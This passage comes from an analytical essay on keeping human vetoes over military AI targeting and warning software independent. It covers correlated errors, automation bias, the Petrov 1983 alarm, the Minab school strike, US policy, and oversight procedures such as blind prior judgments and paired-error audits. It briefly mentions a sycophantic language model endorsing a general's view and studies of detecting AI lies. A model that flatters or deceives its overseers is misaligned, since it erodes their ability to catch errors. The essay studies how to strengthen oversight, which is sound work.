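To show that the operators were biased, an investigator would need to know how often Lavender was wrong, what contrary evidence the operators could see, and whether they checked names from human analysts more carefully. None of this is public. The Israeli experiments can't substitute for it, because participants who know that researchers are studying them may be more careful than officers with a long list to get through. Officers in Gaza could therefore have approved Lavender's names hastily even if the aversion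 to machine advice in the experiments was real.

Officers who distrust a machine may still approve more strikes than they did without it. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software can weaken restraint by producing lawful targets much faster than people can. In their example, human analysts find a hundred targets in a year and an AI system finds fifty in a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the human analysts' targets but only 20 per cent of the machine's, strikes would still rise from 80 to 3,650 a year.

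## Whether the machine and the operator make the same mistakes

Suppose a general approves a strike on water tankers because she, like the software, mistakes them for launchers. The software's label may have changed her mind, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. In both cases she fails to veto a mistaken strike, but training her to resist the software would help only if she had relied on it.

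### Where the agreement comes from

If the general watches the drone footage before anyone shows her the software's label and still mistakes what she sees for launchers, she has made the same mistake as the software without being influenced by it. The causes that lead several officers to make the same mistake can also affect an officer and a machine. A false database entry misleads both an officer who reads it and a program that searches it. The analysts who labelled the software's training images may have taken the same targeting course as the general, and a good decoy could fool either the general or the software. Language models also learn from human writing and ratings, so they can pick up mistakes that are common among people.

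An operator and a machine that would have disagreed may agree once one has the other's answer. The general might have said "tankers" if asked before she saw the figure of 87 per cent, but approved the strike after seeing it. The experiments with nuclear warnings and aircraft silhouettes tested for this kind of deference. The machine's output can also shift towards the person's view, as when a sycophantic language model endorses what the general has just typed. A targeting program could shift in the same way, but more slowly, if engineers retrained it on targets that commanders had approved, because the retraining would treat every approval, even a mistaken one, as a correct answer.

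Operators may pick up the software's errors over time. A lieutenant who learned to recognise launchers from the software's labels may repeat its mistakes even when it is switched off. An army that tested him without the software would find that his errors overlapped with the software's, and might wrongly blame the footage rather than his training.

An army could separate the two causes by randomly assigning officers to judge the same cases with or without the software. Any overlap between the software's errors and the unaided officers' errors is shared error. If the aided officers' errors overlap more with the software's, the extra overlap comes from using it.

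### From 20 missed errors to 67

This example covers 1,000 cases in which a strike would be a mistake. The software recommends striking in 100 of them, and an operator working without it would choose to strike in 200. A strike goes ahead only if the software recommends it and the operator approves. All its inputs are invented, including the correlation and the rate of deference.

If their errors are independent, the operator's 20 per cent error rate also applies to the 100 cases where the software is wrong, so she approves 20 mistaken strikes and stops 80.

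If their errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is

q = mo + r√(m(1 − m)o(1 − o))

where m is the software's error rate, o is the unaided operator's, and r is the correlation between their errors. This is the earlier formula for two officers, rearranged and extended to judges with different error rates. With r = 0.3, it gives 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056, so both are wrong in 56 of the 1,000 cases. The operator now misses 56 per cent of the software's errors instead of 20 per cent, although she is just as accurate overall.

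That leaves 44 cases in which she would have objected. If she defers to the software in a quarter of them, another 11 mistaken strikes go ahead, for a total of 67, or 6.7 per cent of all cases. In general, the share of cases in which a mistaken strike goes ahead is q + d(m − q), where d is the rate at which she defers.

| Mistaken strikes per 1,000 cases | No deference | Deference in a quarter of would-be objections |
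|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 | 40 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 56 | 67 |

With these inputs, eliminating deference would prevent 11 of the 67 mistaken strikes, while making the errors independent without changing deference would prevent 27. An army that knew only how many mistaken strikes went ahead could not tell which problem it had, because independent errors with 45 per cent deference would let through 56, the same number as a correlation of 0.3 with no deference.

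With these error rates, the correlation cannot go above about 0.67, which it reaches when the operator misses every one of the software's errors, so 0.3 is higher than it may sound. A correlation of 0.3 could arise if a false record misled both the software and the operator in about 48 cases and they erred independently in the rest, which would add about 8 shared errors by coincidence. The operator could not find those 48 errors by reading the same record more carefully.

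Deference can also prevent mistakes. Suppose the operator could order strikes without the software's recommendation. Working alone, she would mistakenly order strikes in another 144 cases in which the software correctly advises restraint. If she deferred in a quarter of those as well, she would avoid 36 mistakes. Her total would fall from 200 mistaken strikes to 175, and a headquarters that tracked only her overall accuracy would record an improvement, even though she would now catch only 33 of the software's 100 errors instead of 44.

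### How much human and machine errors overlap

The available measurements come from civilian tasks. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and AI models could spot fake photographs of the sort that appear in insurance claims and consumer disputes. They paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 synthetic versions from six image generators. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 pictures, while four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged all 1,400.

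People tended only weakly to be right and wrong on the same pictures as any one model, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.34. Correlations between pairs of models were much higher, between 0.66 and 0.84, although the four models came from three companies. A person was therefore a much more independent check on a model than another model was.

Even this weak correlation had a noticeable effect. By the study's figures, about 26 per cent of all the pictures fooled most of the people who saw them, but this rose to about 45 per cent among pictures that fooled most of the models. Some of the overlap came from pictures that were hard for both people and models. Both caught more than 90 per cent of the fakes from one generator, Qwen-Image-Plus. On fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, people did no better than chance and the models caught about 6 per cent. An enemy forging evidence of a missile depot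 would presumably use the generator whose fakes are harder to detect.

People sometimes caught fakes by noticing things that the models' explanations almost never mentioned. All four models classified a picture of burnt toast beside fresh diced tomatoes as real, and their explanations cited its natural textures and lighting. A participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way. But people also rejected 51 per cent of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are common in real ones. A general who relied on a similar hunch might stop a justified strike.

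The true correlation between the models and people may be higher than the study suggests, because each picture received only about two human answers on average, and chance variation in those answers would tend to hide some of the overlap. The models resembled each other partly because all four leaned towards calling pictures real. None ever rejected a real photograph. All four models are at least one generation old.

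A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found more overlap between human and machine errors. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting lies told by an AI, unsafe plans for a robot and false factual claims. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the human answer, then compared it with answers from versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Human errors correlated at 0.41 with the models' errors, and the two models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other.

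People working without AI help answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were also wrong 63.3 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, that figure would have been 37.5 per cent.

Combining three people's answers may have raised the correlation, because a vote removes some of the mistakes that only one person makes and leaves those that most people make. A single operator might make more mistakes overall, but those mistakes might overlap less with the machine's. The overlap also varied by task. People corrected the models fairly often when the question was whether an AI was being deceptive, but on questions about bias the models were much more often right where people were wrong. An army could not assume that a correlation measured on one kind of target applied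 to another.

There is no known public measurement of how often a military system and its operators make the same mistakes, although armed forces may hold unpublished figures. The closest public figures are for accuracy. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article on the website of Argentina's national defence university, cites specialists who put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Even if both figures applied to the same images, they would show only that the analysts missed somewhere between none and 40 per cent of Maven's errors.

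### When assistance removes useful corrections

Two judges are complementary if each is right in some cases where the other is wrong, so a good way of combining their answers could be more accurate than either judge alone. Shi and colleagues found that if someone could always choose the right answer whenever either the people or Sonnet had given it, accuracy would rise to 78 per cent, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone.

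But in a real decision, nobody knows in advance whether the human or the machine is right. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the human and machine answers across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the results averaged 0.3 points below simply using whichever source was more accurate.

With a veto, nobody has to decide whether the human or the machine is right, because disagreement is enough to stop the order, even when the human is mistaken. In this study, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. If these had been strike decisions and every disagreement had stopped a strike, the human objections would have been wrong more often than right. That might be acceptable for strikes that could widen a war, but probably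 not for routine ones.

The researchers also tested two ways of using AI to help people. In one, Sonnet offered up to three answers with short reasons, in random order and without marking a preferred one. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the person. Both were meant to keep people thinking, unlike a display that shows one recommendation and a confidence figure.

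With three answers to choose from, people were right on 20.6 per cent of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, down from 36.7 per cent without help. With the smaller questions, their accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People did better on the questions the models had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed in the first case and rose by two points in the second, even though they caught far fewer of the models' mistakes. The same happened in the example with 175 mistaken strikes.

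People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was on the list. On a test about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the others was right, only 11 per cent of those who chose from the list picked the right one. With the smaller questions, people often had little to do because Gemini had already filled in answers. On one set about world cultures, it had filled in 96 per cent of them.

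Part of the drop may have other causes. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without help, so the groups may have differed. They also scored people against the answers each model gave alone, which were not always the answers people saw. On two sets of questions, the model working alone could search the web but the assistant could not. These flaws make the size of the effect uncertain, though the drop was large with both methods.

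Taken at face value, the result means that assistance removed about 40 per cent of the corrections people would otherwise have made. If deferring to the machine cut the operator's corrections by the same share in the worked example, about 74 mistaken strikes per 1,000 cases would go ahead instead of 67.

### Petrov's reasons for doubt

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer there indicated that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the satellite's sensors.

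In interviews many years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. Only some of them relied on evidence the same fault could have corrupted.

| Reason for doubt | Where it came from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A real first strike would use far more than five missiles | Knowledge of military strategy | An attack could start small |
| The satellite system was new and had flaws | His own work on the system | It applied to true warnings too |
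| Staff watching the satellite pictures saw no missiles | The warning system itself | Poor light could hide a launch |
| Ground radar detected nothing | Separate sensors | Radar could not see distant missiles at first |

Petrov's most useful reason for doubting the alarm was his belief about how a nuclear war would begin, because it came from outside the warning system and he held it before the alarm sounded. Like the participant who rejected the burnt toast, he asked whether anyone would do what the machine had detected. But this reason worked only because the false alarm looked implausible. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. An officer who relied only on Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would have found that alarm more convincing.

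His distrust of the system also came from outside that night's data. It gave him a reason to doubt every alarm but could not help him tell a false one from a real one. The report from the staff watching the pictures was less independent, because the computer relied on the same satellites. A person might have seen nothing unusual in a cloud that the computer classified as a launch, or might have made the same mistake.

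Ground radar was the best check on a satellite error because reflected sunlight would not affect it. But it could not detect missiles launched from the United States until they had risen above the horizon, many minutes into their flight. The lack of radar detections in the first few minutes was therefore only weak evidence against an attack, and Petrov had to report before radar could confirm or rule one out. He later put the chance that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty.

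Petrov was also under strong pressure to accept the system's warning. He had no chance to form a view before the alarm, and the system rated the warning as highly reliable, but his distrust of the system helped him resist.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass his assessment up to commanders who could take it to the Soviet leadership. By calling the alarm false, he made it much less likely that they would consider a launch, but they could have disagreed with him. He did not hold a veto point over a launch, because he could neither fire missiles nor forbid anyone else to fire them. He also did not refuse an order to launch, since nobody had given one.

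Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because any decision to launch needed confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so. But if the claim was true, the radar gave the Soviet Union another chance to catch the error after Petrov.

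New warning software could strengthen or weaken these separate checks. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. She also describes proposals for AI to spot faulty sensors, which might have flagged the 1983 alarm. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology to combine information from several sources. If it gave an officer one combined verdict, she might not see that the satellites indicated missiles while the radar showed nothing, a disagreement that might have made her doubt the verdict.

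### A school that a database listed as a base

In the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, people and software may have made the same mistake because they relied on the same record. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. US databases still listed it as a military site ten years later.

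Only one of the two official inquiries has published its findings. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also found that US forces had failed to check properly that the building was a military objective. The US government rejects the report.

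The Pentagon's investigation is known only through leaks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials considered the inquiry almost complete months ago, while the Pentagon insisted in October that it was continuing. In March, people briefed on its preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied an outdated label, and that officers at Central Command had then used that data to create the strike coordinates.

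If that account is right, every person or program that relied on the label would tend to treat the school as a military target. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says staff remained highly confident that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. Maven processed the site, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

That doesn't show that Maven made the original mistake. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. The New York Times' sources said investigators had considered AI and other software as a cause but thought human error much more likely. A similar mistake happened in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters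 of a Yugoslav arms agency and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

People may still have relied too much on the software. Staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Such reliance would be an effect of contact with the software, but it differs from changing one's mind to match a recommendation, because an officer who assumes that the machine has checked a record's age may never form her own judgement about it. To show that this happened at Minab, investigators would need evidence that reviewers skipped a check they would otherwise have made. Reviewers could also have skipped a check for lack of time, given the pace of the first day's strikes.

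Another account suggests that people ignored a warning from their software. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform had flagged old records for checking, but commanders set the alerts aside to move faster. One of CNN's sources said, "It was obviously old info." *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) cites two sources who said that setting the alerts aside directly contributed to the strike on the school.

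Those alerts may have been hard to use. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. If most fixed sites carried the same warning, it would not have distinguished the school from the others. A program that objects to every order has the same problem, because its objections don't help anyone find the mistaken orders. The warning still gave commanders a good reason to recheck all of those sites or postpone striking them. Fixed sites are easier to postpone than mobile launchers because they will still be there the next day.

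Better evidence was available, including the analyst's 2019 note in the disconnected system. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times cites. Semafor notes that software can compare old and new satellite pictures to find changes that people miss, but that it is not known whether anyone requested this check. A person with a search engine or a program with recent pictures might therefore have corrected the error by using evidence other than the database label.

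The Free Press Journal says that officials relied on satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school, but that commercial pictures from 2018 already showed painted buildings and a football field. Pictures taken around 2019 should have shown them too, so perhaps the officials' pictures were older than reported, or someone misread them. Older pictures would have misled any reviewer, human or machine, but a careful second reviewer might have caught a misreading.

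The UN mission found that US forces were relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the old label may not have been the only reason for the strike, and reviewers may have treated the report about the commander as separate confirmation that the building was military. Whether it was separate depends on its source, which neither government has disclosed.

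Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to The Free Press Journal. The feature could help if it can reach information outside the main database, such as the 2019 note. If it only compares entries within the database, it may flag nothing, because every entry may list the school as a naval base.

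## Rules and procedures for keeping the veto independent

An army that wants its general to catch what the software misses can require this by rule or build it into staff procedures. Most current rules require only that a person take part in the decision. That person may have no power to refuse, and even someone who can refuse may be relying on the same wrong label that caused the software's error. Requiring a person to take part is easier than requiring that they be able to refuse, and much easier than requiring that they judge independently.

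### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that people be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with partly or fully autonomous weapons. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Neither requirement means a person must approve every strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation.

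The directive probably doesn't apply to the depot software, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways found that it excludes systems that only recommend targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover targeting software, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it flies. Even under this reading, the directive wouldn't cover the depot software if a general has to approve each strike.

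Rosen and Anderson-Samways would close the gap by extending the directive to decision-support systems. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and systems to keep readable logs of how they reached a recommendation. These changes would slow down a careless headquarters, but they wouldn't make its reviewers independent if everyone still read the same package.

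The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct, but its public text doesn't call for anyone to form a judgement separately from the software.

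Military doctrine may be moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage concerns the future, and a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If such systems arrive, the monitoring person's failure to object could be treated as consent.

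### Who must decide on a nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not specify who besides the decision-maker may object or where the warning of an attack may come from, so a president who ordered a launch because of an AI model's false alarm would still be complying with it. The statement is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to check the other's command system.

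American policy has sometimes gone further. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's decision or carrying it out. Petrov's job was to inform a decision, so this wording would protect a role like his. Guidance accompanying Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing the human from either kind of action.

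NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* also notes. The replacement's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban survives in another form.

Congress chose narrower wording in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Two missile officers turning their keys would satisfy this principle, even if the president had ordered the launch in response to a false warning.

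A draft of the 2027 act would add a ban on AI making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved this ban but left out one on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. Software could therefore pick the targets and write the threat assessment, as long as a person decided to launch.

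The Senate draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI generally come closer to requiring a human who can refuse. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses. A House subcommittee's draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, also has sections on AI incident reporting and on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

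None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes negotiations over a final text. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's prospects as uncertain because control of Congress was about to change and the parties disagreed about spending and Iran.

### A promise to train people

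The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the only one of these rules that mentions automation bias. The United States launched the voluntary declaration in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, partly to reduce that bias, and should have safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version of November 2023 dropped it. NSPM-11 neither reaffirms nor abandons the declaration, but it does order a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations.

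Training is a weak safeguard by itself. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Officers might do better after practising on simulated failures than after taking a course, but they could still make the same mistakes as the software even when they don't defer to it.

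| Rule | Must a human act? | Must the human be able to refuse? | Must the human judge independently? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Not for every strike | Only as far as "appropriate" judgement requires | No | Pentagon policy, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
| US–China statement | Yes, for nuclear use | Not specified | No | Not binding |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Yes, for nuclear launch | Operators must be able to intervene | No | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
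| Political Declaration | Not for every decision | States should be able to switch systems off | No, but training should reduce automation bias | Voluntary |

### Answering before the machine does

Because the rules don't require independence, an army would have to build it into its staff procedures. The easiest way is to have people answer before they see the software's answer. At the depot, the analyst would get the drone footage without the launcher label or the figure of 87 per cent. She would record what she thought the vehicles were and how sure she was, then open the software's entry. She could still change her mind, but her first answer would stay on file for the general to see.

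There is no direct evidence that having operators commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice works for strike decisions, since none of the experiments on operators varied when people saw the advice. In medicine, Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge before they see a model's output, or at the same time as the model. But they also cite a trial in which medical students made no fewer diagnostic errors after learning "cognitive forcing", a set of habits for questioning one's first impression. Committing to an answer before seeing advice is a different exercise, but it might also fail.

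The software should not see the analyst's answer either. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the model answered after the clinician, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first. The comparison comes from 58 cases that the researchers analysed after the trial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

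At best, judging first removes only the errors caused by deference. In the earlier worked example, deference caused 11 of the 67 mistaken strikes. In the other 56, the operator independently made the same mistake as the software.

Hiding the software's label may not hide its assessment, because an analyst who sees only sites flagged as suspicious knows how the software classified each one. The army could mix in ordinary sites so that she can't tell which ones the software flagged. Adding one ordinary site for every four flagged ones would increase her workload by 25 per cent.

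Writing down an answer might take a minute, a quarter of the time the general has. The analyst can do it when the site first enters the system, before there is a deadline. For the general, it may be enough to look at the footage and say "launchers", "tankers" or "can't tell" before an aide reveals the recommendation.

### A second route to the facts

Somebody has to look at different evidence to catch the 56 errors that the operator and the software share. An army could give one reviewer a separate source of data, such as another sensor or records that never pass through the targeting database. That reviewer should record her judgement before talking to the others, for the same reason the analyst should.

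An independent reviewer can catch more of the software's errors than the operator does, even with worse data. In the worked example, the operator misjudges 200 of the 1,000 cases and misses 56 of the software's 100 errors, because the operator's errors and the software's have a correlation of 0.3. A reviewer with blurrier pictures who misjudges 350 of the 1,000 cases, but independently of the software, would miss only 35 of its errors. She would probably also object to more strikes that are sound, so her veto is better suited to strikes that could widen a war than to routine ones.

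Ground radar gave the Soviet Union this kind of check in 1983, since sunlight on clouds could not cause a false radar reading. At Minab, the school's website and the analyst's 2019 note could both have contradicted the database. People remember these cases because the errors were so serious. The cases show how a second source can expose an error, but not how often one would raise a false alarm.

Reviewers cannot easily tell whether two sources are independent. If someone built one database by copying another, a reviewer who consults both will find the same wrong label twice and become more confident in it. Each entry would need a record of its source and when it was last checked. Separate sensors can also share a weakness, because a well-built decoy may fool both a drone and a satellite.

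Another drone pass over the depot takes about twenty minutes, which could let real launchers escape. Waiting to check a fixed site gives up far less military advantage, since the building will still be there tomorrow. An army can also start the second check when it adds a site to the target list, before a commander wants to strike, but it has to repeat the check if months go by.

### Someone who never opens the target list

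A reviewer with her own data may still have learned from the software's labels what a launcher looks like. Keeping one adviser off the system would prevent this. He would work from raw reports and maps and never see the rankings or confidence figures. He might well be the one to question a strike on a depot ninety kilometres inside a country where no previous strike has gone deeper than twenty.

The evidence for keeping an adviser who works without AI is indirect. Shi and colleagues found that AI assistance removed about 40 per cent of the corrections people would otherwise have made, which suggests that somebody working without it would make more of them. But their participants worked alone on short questions, and no known experiment has compared headquarters that keep an unassisted adviser with those that don't.

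One person holding the veto could not review every target on a modern list. At fifteen minutes each, 1,000 targets a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Ten escalatory orders a day would take two and a half hours, so one person could do the reviews if the army reserves them for those orders.

The dissenting officer may also struggle to be heard. The others will arrive with a finished proposal while he has only his own notes, an imbalance George warned about in multiple advocacy. Rotating officers through the post for a few months at a time might help because they would understand the software they were arguing against, but they would also bring whatever habits they had picked up from it.

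Amoei and colleagues suggest sending a case to a second clinician when the first clinician and a model disagree, because always deferring to one side would waste the other's independent judgment. Hospitals need a way to settle such disagreements, since withholding treatment can be as harmful as giving it. If an army did the same, the off-system adviser could overrule the general's objection, so she could no longer stop a strike on her own. For an escalatory strike, it would be safer to let the disagreement stop the order and to use the second opinion when deciding whether to propose the strike again.

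### Making an objection hard to lose

An analyst's note about water tankers at a depot helps only if it reaches someone who can refuse to strike the depot. A system could attach each objection to the target so that nobody later in the process could delete it, and require the person approving the strike to open it and write a short reply. The record should also include refusals, so that if a general rejects the depot and it reappears on the next target list, the next officer can see that she refused and why.

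Keeping the veto independent requires a record of analysts' doubts, but the proposals described above focus on the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs of its reasoning, and the Senate draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would preserve the data and logic behind target selection. Neither record would include an analyst's doubts unless someone added them.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, lets diplomats send objections to the department's leaders, who must reply. The rules forbid retaliation against dissenters but do not let them veto a decision. Dissenters can also use the channel to argue for escalation. In 2016, 51 officials used it to urge air strikes against the Syrian government, and President Barack Obama did not change his policy. Replies can take weeks, so a military headquarters would need something much faster.

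A two-line note takes seconds to write and read, but the time adds up if everybody writes notes to protect themselves. Readers can easily skip "Data may be outdated" when it appears on a thousand entries, and the old-record warnings before the Minab strike may have had this problem. A specific note such as "Hoses visible on vehicles 3 and 7" gives the general something to check. The army could require objectors to name a fact or a missing piece of evidence, though a strict rule might silence an officer whose doubt is sound but hard to put into words.

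Software cannot easily protect officers from retaliation. A commander can punish an officer for objecting by assigning a poor posting two years later, without mentioning the objection. Sealed answers help a little because everyone has to give one, so no one has to stand out by volunteering an objection.

### Software that can stop but not start

If software can detect problems that people miss, an army might let it pause a strike but not order one. The program could hold the depot strike because the sources disagree or because a record is seven years old. Only a named person could then release the strike, after checking the problem and writing down a reason, and that person could always leave it on hold.

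The program is appealing because its mistakes would mostly cause delays. A false pause delays a justified strike, while a missed problem leaves the army where it would have been without the program. The Gothenburg railway signals worked on the same principle, though stopping is much riskier for an air defence battery with a missile coming in than for a train.

No public test of such a pause in targeting is available, so any estimate of the time it would take rests on assumptions. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets in a day are mistaken, and the software pauses 6 of those along with 5 per cent of the sound ones. That makes about 56 pauses, of which about one in nine would be for a mistaken target. At ten minutes each, they would take officers a little over nine hours in total. Three officers could handle them in half a shift, but if the pauses arrived together, some strikes would be delayed by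 hours.

Officers under that pressure would look for ways to clear pauses quickly. If anyone can dismiss a pause with one click, it works no better than an alert. Requiring officers to give a reason slows dismissal, and a monthly record of who dismissed which pauses might show whether officers were still reading them. This setup also encourages the shirking that Sagan described.

An enemy could exploit the pause by making launchers look like ambulances. The same trick works on conscientious humans, but software can repeat the error at every site at once. For nuclear retaliation, a pause that an attacker might trigger would raise all the objections to giving a second official a veto, plus the fear of hacking. A pause is much easier to defend for a conventional strike on a fixed target.

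It also matters who controls the pause. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. A pause that officers control and can lift would fit that policy, but a model that a vendor built to refuse certain requests might not, regardless of its effect on safety.

### Counting the mistakes that both make

An army that adopts any of these procedures needs to know whether its people and its software err on different cases. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit for hospitals that are considering a language model as a second opinion. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough, because two models can each be right 90 per cent of the time while one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches their mistakes.

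In the audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan for each case without seeing the model's output. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. Evaluators compare both answers with a reference standard, a method they chose in advance for deciding the right answer. Each case then falls into one of four groups.

Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 invented cases:

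| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 of 1,000 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), but they are both wrong in 15. An error correlation of only about 0.10 is enough to raise the share of the model's errors that the clinicians miss from 9.5 per cent to 20 per cent.

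The hospital sets its limits before the audit. It might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could cause serious harm. It then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, to see how many of the model's errors they still catch. After an important update to the model, the hospital repeats the whole process.

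The test requires discouragingly large audits. At the error rates in the example, even a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass the 1.2 test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Small audits fail because 7 or 15 shared errors are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If about 1 per cent of cases involve serious harm, an audit of 1,000 will contain about ten such cases.

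The proposal is conceptual. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a four-way count for its own clinicians and a fixed language model. An army could copy the method, but it would have to decide what to use in place of the correct diagnosis.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Exercises are the cleanest substitute. The army parks real launchers and tankers on a training range, films them, and gives the footage to officers and software. It can also add outdated records or deliberate contradictions. The army knows the right answers, but the officers may know that they are being tested, and an enemy's decoys may not resemble the army's own.

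It would be more realistic to use past cases in which later evidence has settled the facts, such as whether a building was a barracks or a school. The army would have to show officers and software only what was available at the time, and remove cases that either had already seen. The software's training data may contain the answers, which would make the software look better than it is.

Damage reports from real strikes are already available, but they are badly biased. They cover the targets that commanders approved, so the army rarely learns whether a refused strike would have been justified. A report may also rely on the same sensor that caused the original mistake, and burned-out tankers can look like burned-out launchers.

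An army could reduce that bias by picking sites at random, whether or not anyone wanted to strike them, and sending a second drone to each. At twenty minutes a visit, 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours of flying and 20,000 would take about 6,700. A well-equipped force could complete the smaller check over several months, but the larger one would tie up drones needed for the war.

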